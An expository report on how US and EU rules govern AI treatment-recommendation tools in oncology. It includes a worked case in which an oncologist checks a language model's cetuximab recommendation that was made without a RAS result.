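Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail the requirement in three ways. First, the real basis of an answer is probability calculations that no clinician can inspect, and an explanation written afterwards is just more output. Second, the citations may be invented or may not support the claim. Third, a confident recommendation usually hides how uncertain the model was, so it may satisfy the wording of the guidance but not its purpose.

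The first objection is too broad if it means that a clinician must follow the calculation itself. That requirement would rule out most machine learning, which the FDA explicitly accepts as a method. The guidance seems to concern medical grounds that a clinician can assess, such as a trial or guideline and the facts that make it relevant to the patient.

The FDA also asks for more than general evidence. The mammogram software failed the requirement partly because clinicians could not see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", but describes this as an aid, not a separate condition.

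Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for colon cancer treatment. The labelling describes how a language model searches the current NCCN guidelines and drafts advice, and gives the product's results on 1,000 past patients. For our patient, the screen lists stage III disease, mismatch repair deficiency and a normal DPYD result. The assistant recommends chemotherapy with atezolizumab and links to the guideline and the ATOMIC trial. The oncologist can check all of this, so the product appears to provide most of what the FDA recommends.

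The list could still be unfaithful. The model might have recommended the combination because the referral letter mentioned it, and then found facts and sources to support it. If so, it might make the same recommendation for another patient whose letter mentions atezolizumab, even if that patient's tumour is not mismatch repair deficient. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but this would show whether clinicians understand the explanation, not whether it is true. A developer could check that with a removal test, but the FDA does not ask for one in its guidance.

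A language model can therefore probably meet the fourth criterion if "basis" means the medical reasons for the advice, but if it means whatever produced the advice for this patient, current models cannot reliably show it. The guidance does not directly address language models, so companies can choose the interpretation that is easier to meet until the FDA or a court rejects it.

Even on the easier reading, a company that builds on someone else's model has trouble describing the training data. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises makers of such products to consider whether training data are accessible enough for clinicians to complete their review. The large AI companies generally do not publish their training data, so a developer that uses their models can describe its own guideline library and validation patients but not everything the model learned from. An oncologist could not tell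 from the label whether the model had been trained on outdated treatment advice.

Clinicians may also lack the time to review the basis of a recommendation, even when it is available. In its examples of software that meets the requirement, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. In the Brazilian breast cancer study, a full check took several times as long as a typical tumour board discussion.

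### The dispute over the looser rule

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Part of the argument for it is access. A company that can skip FDA review can release a tool sooner and update it more easily when a guideline changes. This could matter most to hospitals without specialists, such as the Mongolian one that relied on Watson.

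Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy also objected on legal grounds in April 2024, arguing that the 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act. The act does refer only to "recommendations", without requiring a list or excluding urgent decisions. On this view, Congress trusted trained professionals to judge advice whose basis they can see.

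The 2022 rule also gave developers an odd incentive to add a worse treatment when only one was suitable, because this turned the output into a list and helped the software meet the third criterion. Judging by the radiology trial with GPT-4, lists are not clearly safer than single answers. The FDA's earlier assumption about single answers is therefore a weak reason to oppose the change.

Critics have a stronger argument about what happens before a tool is sold. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that research has to keep up with deployment now that the FDA has relaxed important requirements. The exemption relies mainly on the clinician's review to protect patients, but in experiments, explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Clinicians may also get out of the habit of checking a tool that is usually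 right.

FDA review would not necessarily fill the gap. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the agency had approved by August 2024. No clinical performance study had been done for 24% of them, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) adds that the public summaries for most cleared AI devices lack details of study design, sample size and patient demographics. A clinician might learn more from a thorough label on exempt software than from the public summary of a cleared device, although the device's maker has to submit evidence to the FDA, which can reject it.

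The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual because the changes were more than minor. People can comment on the guidance at any time, but the agency did not have to consider objections before the new policy took effect. A draft would have let hospitals ask beforehand who decides that only one option is appropriate.

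Commentators disagree about how much the revision changed. Covington argues in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it is not a fundamental deregulation, since many existing policies remain. That seems right for software that analyses images or supports urgent decisions. But the revision could make a large practical difference for tools that recommend one treatment from a written record for non-urgent decisions, as many language-model products would.

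### Generative AI and general chatbots

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A US oncologist who took treatment advice from a language model at that time was therefore using a product the FDA had not authorised as a generative device. In Europe, Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that searches guidelines and published studies, was certified as a medical device in 2025.

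The FDA has begun to consider how to review such products. Its advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025. In 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to at least two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status is meant to speed development and review but does not permit sale.

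In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change any policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to rate risk by two factors: how far the software directs or takes an action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that drafts a chemotherapy plan for an oncologist to approve would rate lower on the first factor than one that orders the drugs itself, but both could rate high on the second.

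Because nobody can test every possible question and answer, the paper also suggests assessing generative devices somewhat like doctors, through examinations, supervision and public reporting. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. These ideas rely on testing performance rather than on explanation, which is the basis of the Cures Act exemption. Companies that supply the underlying models could give the FDA confidential information about them, which might help its reviewers but would not help an oncologist using the device.

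The paper leaves open which generative tools are devices. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-factor approach but wants software outside the legal definition of a device left out. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance.

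Until then, regulation depends largely on what a company says its product is for. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, even though people use them for medical questions. Under the guidance, however, software intended to give treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, because the exemption covers only software for healthcare professionals. The same language model could therefore be unregulated as a general chatbot, exempt in an assistant that shows clinicians its sources, and a device in an app that advises patients on chemotherapy. An oncologist who pastes a case into the general chatbot gets no labelling about suitable patients, required inputs or validation in cancer care.

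Many companies deliberately stay close to the boundary of FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with a focus on administrative work or following established guidelines. Hospitals may not know whether the FDA regulates a particular product. *Bridging the gap* observes that health systems know some of the software they use falls under FDA oversight, but unclear rules and light enforcement allow the practice to continue.

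A hospital can ask the vendor whether its product is an authorised device, an exempt tool or a device covered by enforcement discretion. If the vendor claims an exemption, the hospital can request the information the FDA recommends for the fourth criterion and compare it with what the product shows for a few real patients. If the vendor relies on enforcement discretion, the hospital can ask who decided that only one treatment was appropriate and when they last reviewed that decision.

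## Disclosure rules for health-record software in the US and for medical AI in the EU

Under the FDA's exemption, developers decide how to explain their software. A separate US rule, HTI-1, specified what makers of electronic health records had to disclose about predictive tools, but those requirements end on 28 December 2026. EU law requires more, although the AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. Most of these rules cover general information about a tool, such as its purpose and training data, and very few require disclosure of the reasons for a particular patient's recommendation.

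### What HTI-1 made available

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so nearly all of them have it. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* estimates that certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

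Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and maintenance. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a predictive tool is one that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Software that learned to recommend chemotherapy would therefore qualify if the record system's developer supplied it, but a chatbot in a separate browser window would not.

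The invented entry below is for a tool that recommends treatment after colon cancer surgery. It shows only some of the attributes.

| Attribute | Entry | What an oncologist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults with stage II or III colon cancer | The tool is not for rectal or metastatic cancer |
| Inputs | Age, stage, kidney function, other illnesses | It does not receive DPYD or mismatch repair results |
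| Training data | 9,400 patients treated at 12 US hospitals, 2014 to 2023 | It learned from care that predates the ATOMIC results |
| External validation | First choice matched the treatment given to 81% of 1,100 patients | It often agrees with doctors, but its effect on survival is unknown |
| Fairness | First choice matched for 67 of 90 Black patients (74%) | Agreement may be lower, but the plausible range is about 65% to 82% |
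| Updates | Yearly, most recently in January 2025 | The treatment options may be out of date |

The list of inputs is the most useful part of the entry for our patient with stage III disease. If the tool never receives the DPYD result, the oncologist cannot take a recommendation for capecitabine as a sign that the result was normal, and has to check it. The oncologist can use the entry to rule out some reasons for the advice, but not to tell which of the remaining facts led to it, because the entry is the same for every patient, whether the tool chose FOLFOX or CAPOX.

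For a language model that reads the whole record, the listed inputs might be "clinical notes and laboratory reports", which covers almost everything in it. Such a list would probably not have revealed that the tool in the hypothetical audit could use a typed DPYD result but not a scanned one.

Even a compliant entry could have gaps, because HTI-1 let developers state that certain information, such as external validation, was not available. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as saying it dropped a proposal that software clearly indicate when another company's attributes were missing. Clinicians also had to know that the entries existed. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

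### What HTI-5 removes

In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the model cards in HTI-5, a wider deregulatory rule. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026 and that the changes to decision support take effect on 28 December. ONC dropped many of its other proposals and removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolished the model cards. Developers also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

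The change also affects rule-based software. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2025), ONC's 2012 requirements for decision support included showing the source of the advice or a literature citation. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the final rule removes all source attributes, including those for evidence-based tools. For a simple rule, such as a warning about a drug in kidney failure, a citation nearly explains the individual advice because it leads to the evidence behind the rule. Developers may still show citations, but certification will not require them.

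ONC argued mainly that the model cards were little used. The law firm Reed Smith summarised the proposal as citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion for all of HTI-5, so the figure does not show what the model cards cost. Hospitals are also unlikely to see lower prices, since ONC assumes developers will invest the savings in new technology, according to The Legal 500.

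The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) argued that model cards can reveal a tool's potential for biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by describing the patients in its training data. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the work of vetting AI would shift to them, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

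ONC's case is weakest where it relies on the FDA. Much decision-support software is exempt from FDA review, and the FDA relaxed its policy on single-treatment recommendations in the same year. Exempt software must still let clinicians review the basis of its advice, so Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in concluding that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for many of these tools.

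A hospital can still require the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, along with a new entry after each update. A large hospital system may well succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Some commenters also warned that developers could sell the removed functions back to hospitals as premium features. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosures.

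### How EU law classifies a treatment tool

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as choosing treatment for an individual patient. EU law has no general exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. In the Snitem case of 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a program that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

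The Medical Device Regulation then assigns the software to a risk class. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, but it moves to class IIb if the decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The wrong chemotherapy drug can kill, which suggests class III. However, EU guidance also considers how far the software directs the decision, so an advisory tool may be in a lower class. An independent certification company, called a notified body, must assess products in all three classes before they are sold.

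Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most AI tools that recommend cancer treatment will therefore be high-risk. Annex III of the act separately lists high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Which of these two routes makes a system high-risk affects the right to an explanation.

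The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and member states agreed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that moved the date to 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool already on sale when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so the requirements may change again before 2028.

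### What a European clinician can obtain

Medical-device law already requires instructions for use that tell clinicians the device's purpose, intended patients and users, contraindications, remaining risks and performance. For class III devices, the manufacturer must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. An oncologist could use these documents to find out whether the manufacturer had tested the tool on stage III colon cancer and whether the evidence came from patients' outcomes or only from the tool's agreement with doctors.

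The AI Act will require more detailed instructions, covering accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance in particular groups and the data used for training and testing. They must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer could argue that a product with no such features has nothing to describe.

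Human oversight requires people who can understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the tool. Hospitals must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements give an oncologist a strong basis for refusing to follow a recommendation, but the oncologist may still not recognise a wrong one, since flawed suggestions have misled even physicians trained in AI.

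High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, and a hospital that controls these logs must store them for at least six months. For medical devices, the act does not say exactly what each entry must contain. To investigate a suspicious recommendation by changing one fact and rerunning the case, a hospital would need the input, the software version and the output, not just the time and the user's name. Six months is also short for cancer care, where a recurrence may raise questions about a treatment decision years later. A hospital that wants full logs kept for longer should put this in the contract.

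If the tool relies on another company's general-purpose language model, the AI Act requires that company to give the tool's developer technical documentation and to publish a summary of the model's training content. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. They partly address the difficulty US developers have in describing a model they didn't build, but the summary may be too broad to reveal outdated treatment advice in the training content.

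### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to giving people a right to know the reasons for a decision. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

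However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not the choice of cancer treatment. A tool that recommends chemotherapy is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 would not normally apply to it. A patient whom an AI system gave low priority in an emergency department might therefore have a right to an explanation, while a patient who received the wrong chemotherapy would not, even though that decision can be just as serious.

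The General Data Protection Regulation also lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means, if those decisions affect them significantly. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

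The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

In the colon cancer case, such an explanation might read, "If the tumour had been mismatch repair deficient, the software would have recommended adding atezolizumab." A hospital could verify this with the changed-fact test from the audit. Because the Court's standard includes the word "actually", plausible reasons written by a language model would not meet it if they had not influenced the model's advice. They might still satisfy the looser reading of the FDA's fourth criterion.

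But a treatment decision is not "solely automated" if an oncologist considers the software's advice and then makes the decision. A patient might argue that it is still solely automated where doctors accept nearly everything the software recommends. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relied on it heavily. Whether the same reasoning extends to treatment advice is unsettled. In any case, the right belongs to the patient, so an oncologist cannot use it to demand reasons from the manufacturer.

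| Rule | Information about the tool in general | Reasons for one patient's advice | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US HTI-1 | 31 attributes for predictive tools | None | Ends on 28 December |
| EU medical-device law | Purpose, patients, risks and performance | None | In force |
| AI Act instructions and logs | Accuracy, limits, data and oversight | Help with interpretation, perhaps a useful log | Due to apply to devices in August 2028 |
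| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Does not normally cover cancer treatment tools |
| EU data-protection law | None | How the system used the patient's data | In force, mainly for solely automated decisions |

### Whether people complete and read the disclosures

Software developers told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the US model cards. This is plausible, since a doctor with a full clinic has little time to read 31 attributes, but the developers had a financial interest because they had to pay for the cards. Their reports do not show how often hospital committees used the cards. Nonalgorithmic argues that the main readers were the teams responsible for procurement, governance and safety. A committee could protect thousands of patients by reading one entry and rejecting an unsuitable tool, but a count of how often doctors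 opened the entry would not include this benefit.

Incomplete documentation is a problem in Europe too. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 certified AI products for radiology. The median score was 29.1% of possible points, and the highest was 60.9%. Information about training data and limitations was often missing. They assessed only public documents, so hospitals that bought the products may have received more information.

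Records of a tool's use can reveal problems that general documents do not. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments for payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians' review, which means clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These were payment decisions, and the AI may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, so the 58% is not an error rate. But a hospital that keeps similar records of its treatment tool can find the cases where doctors and software disagree and have a specialist review them.

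## Checking one recommendation for one patient

An oncologist who cannot find out why software recommended a treatment can still check whether it suits the patient. In this hypothetical case, a 64-year-old woman has untreated cancer of the sigmoid colon, on the left side of the body, with liver metastases that surgeons cannot remove. A language-model tool reads her record, which contains no RAS result, and recommends "FOLFOX plus cetuximab". FOLFOX combines fluorouracil, leucovorin and oxaliplatin, and cetuximab is an antibody that blocks the growth receptor EGFR.

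### What the missing result could change

RAS here means the genes KRAS and NRAS. A mutation in either can keep the growth signal switched on even when cetuximab blocks the receptor. *Molecular targets in metastatic colorectal cancer* reports KRAS mutations in 40% to 50% of colorectal cancers and NRAS mutations in 4% to 8%, so there is a roughly even chance that this woman's tumour has one.

Cetuximab could harm a patient with a RAS mutation. The UK label, *Erbitux 5 mg/mL solution for infusion* (emc, updated in September 2026), reports negative effects on survival when doctors added cetuximab to a FOLFOX regimen in patients with RAS mutations. It requires proof of normal ("wild-type") RAS before treatment, and it lists unknown RAS status as a contraindication to combining cetuximab with oxaliplatin. EMA's *Erbitux EPAR product information* has the same contraindication for the EU.

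The US label, FDA's *ERBITUX (cetuximab) injection, for intravenous use* (2021), states that the drug is not indicated when the RAS result is unknown, but it lists "None" under "Contraindications". Anyone who searched only that section would find no objection to the tool's advice. The manufacturer's page, Lilly's *ERBITUX (CETUXIMAB)*, still included the RAS limitation in 2026.

Other test results matter too. OncoDaily's *ESMO 2026 Guideline* (2026) summarises the April guideline of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), which recommends testing every patient for RAS, BRAF, mismatch repair and HER2 at diagnosis, ideally with results within two weeks. The table is based on Guideline Central's (2026) comparison of guidelines and applies to patients fit enough for combination chemotherapy.

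| Test results | ESMO's main first treatment | Is "FOLFOX plus cetuximab" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch repair deficient | Nivolumab with ipilimumab | No |
| Mismatch repair working, RAS mutated | Chemotherapy with bevacizumab | No, and it could do harm |
| Mismatch repair working, BRAF V600E mutation | FOLFOX with encorafenib and cetuximab | Incomplete, because encorafenib is missing |
| Mismatch repair working, RAS and BRAF normal, left-sided tumour | FOLFOX or FOLFIRI with an EGFR antibody | Yes |
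| Mismatch repair working, RAS and BRAF normal, right-sided tumour | Chemotherapy with bevacizumab | Possible under ESMO, but not on the NCCN list |

### Checking the tool's scope and inputs

Before reading the tool's answer, the oncologist writes down a provisional decision: "FOLFOX or FOLFIRI, antibody depends on RAS, BRAF and mismatch repair." Trials have not shown that deciding first improves accuracy, but the note gives the oncologist something to compare with the advice. In this case, writing it also makes it immediately clear that the RAS, BRAF and mismatch repair results are missing. It won't help the oncologist notice things they don't know about, such as a change in the latest guideline.

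Next, the oncologist confirms that the tool is meant for this patient and this decision. Mihaela Aldea, a lung cancer specialist quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), stresses that a patient should resemble the people on whom developers built the tool. If the vendor had tested this tool only on patients with stage III disease after surgery, its advice on metastatic cancer would deserve little weight. Its intended use includes metastatic colorectal cancer, so it passes this check, but it could still make a mistake within that use.

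Third, the oncologist checks what data the tool received by searching the record for KRAS and NRAS results, including in scanned letters and reports from other hospitals. The laboratory may never have run the test, or the tool may have missed the report. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, the oncologist Miriam Koopman warns that missing data in a health record can also lead a language model to invent clinical details. If the tool's summary describes the tumour as "RAS wild-type", the oncologist therefore needs to see the laboratory report.

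A real report can also mislead if the testing was incomplete. The UK label requires testing of three regions (exons 2, 3 and 4) in both genes. An older report might read "KRAS exon 2: no mutation", which covers only one of those six regions. A search for a RAS result would find this report, and only someone who read the details would notice that the other five were untested.

### Checking the guideline and the drug label

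The oncologist then finds the patient's place in the guideline. The branch leading to cetuximab requires normal RAS, so the tool has skipped a step. The oncologist also checks the guideline's date, because relying on an older one could lead them to approve outdated advice or reject current advice. In Guideline Central's comparison, the ESMO and NCCN guidelines date from April 2026, but the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guideline dates from October 2022. The ASCO guideline recommends encorafenib with cetuximab only after earlier treatment, whereas the newer guidelines include the combination, with chemotherapy, as a first treatment.

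Contraindications, interactions and doses need a separate check, because a regimen that suits the tumour can still be dangerous for the patient. Suppose a nurse has recorded that this woman reacts to beef. Software that checks only drug allergies might ignore the entry, but cetuximab contains alpha-gal, a sugar also found in red meat. According to the UK label, a history of red meat allergy or tick bites greatly increases the risk of a severe allergic reaction to the drug. The US label suggests considering a test for alpha-gal antibodies but cautions that a negative result does not rule out a severe reaction. About 90% of severe infusion reactions in cetuximab trials came with the first infusion, so the clinic cannot rely on an earlier, milder reaction as a warning.

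FOLFOX also contains fluorouracil, so the woman needs a DPYD test unless treatment cannot wait. University of Michigan's *How U-M research helped inform new FDA warning to protect cancer patients* dates the boxed warning for fluorouracil to February 2026, four months after the one for capecitabine. A tool last updated between the two warnings might account for the risk with capecitabine but not with fluorouracil. The oncologist also measures her magnesium, potassium and calcium, and checks her heart history because cetuximab with a fluoropyrimidine causes more heart attacks and heart failure than the fluoropyrimidine alone.

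Cetuximab has two schedules. With a body surface area of 1.8 square metres, the woman would receive one of these:

- every two weeks: 500 mg × 1.8 = 900 mg
- weekly: 400 mg × 1.8 = 720 mg the first time, then 250 mg × 1.8 = 450 mg

If the tool wrote "900 mg weekly", the dose would be correct but the schedule wrong, and she would receive twice the intended amount from the second week. The solution also comes in different strengths, so 900 mg is 180 ml of the UK product but 450 ml of the product described in the US label.

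None of these checks can find a fact that nobody recorded. If the nurse hadn't asked about food, the oncologist would have to ask the patient.

### Opening the source and changing the fact

The tool cites CRYSTAL, which is a real trial, so a check for invented references would not flag it. But CRYSTAL tested cetuximab with a different chemotherapy regimen, FOLFIRI, which contains irinotecan in place of oxaliplatin. Cetuximab's US label also lists CRYSTAL among the trials whose later analyses found toxicity without benefit in patients with RAS mutations, so whether the drug suits this patient still depends on the missing test.

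The oncologist can also try the changed-fact test from the hospital audit on copies of the file, so that no invented result enters the real record. One copy lists RAS as normal, another lists a KRAS mutation, and a third lists RAS as untested. A sound tool would recommend cetuximab only for the first copy and request a RAS test for the third.

If the tool stops recommending cetuximab for the mutated tumour but still recommends it for the untested one, it is probably treating a missing result as normal. If it recommends cetuximab in all three cases, it may be ignoring RAS, and colleagues need to know. The patient needs the RAS test whatever the tool recommends, so a busy oncologist can leave this check of the tool to the people responsible for the software.

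### Asking colleagues

A pharmacist can check the dose and would probably suggest panitumumab because of the beef allergy. Panitumumab blocks the same receptor as cetuximab but doesn't carry alpha-gal, and NCCN lists the two drugs together. Like cetuximab, it requires a tumour with normal RAS. A pathologist can say how soon the RAS results will come and whether a blood test for tumour DNA would be faster.

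ESMO recommends that a team discuss every patient with metastatic colorectal cancer at diagnosis, so the tumour board should discuss this woman's case whether or not the oncologist agrees with the tool. The board will give a more independent opinion if it reviews her file before seeing the tool's advice, although it can still repeat an error in the file.

If she is too ill to wait for her RAS result, the board could start with FOLFOX alone and decide about the antibody later. NCCN lists FOLFOX without an antibody for tumours with or without RAS or BRAF mutations, provided that mismatch repair works. Her mismatch repair status and DPYD result would therefore still matter.

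If the tests show normal RAS and BRAF, working mismatch repair and no DPYD variant, the tool's recommendation fits the guideline, apart from the allergy. Making the recommendation without those results was still a mistake.

### What fits into two minutes

The times below are rough estimates for an oncologist who knows the patient and the software.

| Check | What it finds in this case | What it can miss | Time |
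|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision | The antibody depends on missing tests | Anything the oncologist doesn't know | 30 seconds |
| Intended use | No problem | Errors within that use | 10 seconds, if the hospital has a summary |
| Inputs | No RAS result | An incomplete test that looks complete | 50 seconds |
| Allergies and main warnings | The reaction to beef | Facts nobody recorded | 30 seconds |
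| Guideline | A skipped step | A newer guideline | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Full label and dose | DPYD, heart risk, schedule | Facts nobody recorded | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Cited source | Another regimen, and the RAS condition | Studies the tool left out | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Changed fact | How the tool handles missing RAS | Effects of random variation | 5 minutes |
| Pharmacist or board | A safer antibody | Errors in the shared file | Minutes to days |

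The first four checks take two minutes and are enough to reject this recommendation, but not to approve it. No one should start a cancer drug, operate or give radiation after only a two-minute check, because the harm may be permanent. A two-minute check is also not enough when a decisive result is missing, the advice conflicts with the provisional decision, or the patient falls outside the tool's intended use. Advice to measure magnesium before the first infusion needs less checking, because if it is wrong, the woman has an unnecessary blood test.

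### Recording the decision and reporting the error

MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* suggests what a record may later have to show: whether the clinician considered the AI's input, whether and why they overrode it, and what their own reasoning was. For this patient, the note could read:

"On 4 December, version 3.2 of the tool recommended FOLFOX plus cetuximab. The recommendation was not followed. There were no RAS, BRAF, mismatch repair, HER2 or DPYD results on file, and all five tests have been requested. A reaction to beef is recorded. The case goes to the tumour board on 11 December."

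A note explaining the disagreement takes a minute to write and tells the next doctor that the cetuximab recommendation came from software and was made without a necessary test. A note that read only "AI reviewed, disagree" would leave out both the drug and the missing test.

The oncologist should report the error even though nobody gave the drug. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) advises hospitals to handle unsafe AI recommendations like other patient safety events, including near misses. The guidance comes from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and industry. Hospitals can share details through a patient safety organisation without identifying the patient, and can use the FDA's channels if the software is a regulated device. Reporting outside the hospital is voluntary,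 so the number of reports will be a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

### What professional bodies ask

Professional bodies agree that clinicians should know how a tool works and keep control of the decision, but differ in how much they expect from others.

In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI place most duties on hospitals. A hospital should ask vendors how they tested a tool, check it on local patients where possible, monitor it more closely if it influences treatment, and train its users. A hospital that did these things well might have discovered the RAS problem before the oncologist encountered it. But the guidance is voluntary, does not include evaluations of particular tools, and contains no procedure for checking a single recommendation.

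The American Medical Association (AMA) focuses on the software itself. In its June 2025 policy, it calls for clinical tools to give explanations that physicians can interpret and act on, and for an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, to decide whether a tool is explainable. This conflicts with the US exemption for decision-support software, under which developers initially judge their own explanations. The AMA also says that explainability cannot replace evidence such as randomised trials.

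In June 2026 the AMA said that physicians may need to see how a tool grades its evidence. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence and validation. Those standards do not exist yet, but physicians' use of AI has more than doubled in three years, according to *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026).

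ESMO's guidance on language models distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of a hospital. ESMO (2025) calls it the first structured set of recommendations for using these models in oncology. Koopman, who co-wrote the guidance, says users must recognise that reliable output depends on complete and correct input. That warning applies to this case, but someone still has to notice that the input is incomplete. ESMO task forces are preparing further recommendations, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Shaping the use of AI in oncology*.

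Under ASCO's six principles, listed in The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*, developers should take responsibility for their systems and the decisions those systems make. The three specialists in the ASCO report on lung cancer agreed that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions. These positions are compatible if developers answer for defects and clinicians for treatment. But responsibility is harder to assign when a defect leads to the treatment, as it would if the tool had invented a normal RAS result and the oncologist had believed it.

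ASCO's own Guidelines Assistant avoids part of the problem by searching only ASCO guidelines and directing the reader to the original passage. ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, describes it as a way to find guidelines and "not a clinical decision support tool". The oncologist still has to decide whether the passage applies, which for metastatic colorectal cancer includes noticing that the guideline dates from 2022.

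*Oncology's AI Adoption Hinges on Weighing Benefits vs Risks and Confronting Limitations* (Nunnery, 2026) summarises a podcast in which the oncologist Matthew Kurian urged ASCO and NCCN to require prospective validation before anyone integrates AI tools into care. Such a requirement would take some of the burden off individual clinicians, who cannot test a tool's general reliability one patient at a time.

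### Liability for following or overriding the advice

US malpractice law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would do. Here, that means overriding the tool and ordering the RAS test. If the oncologist instead gave cetuximab without a RAS result and the woman's cancer progressed faster, the label and guidelines would be strong evidence against the decision, and the tool's recommendation would probably be a weak defence.

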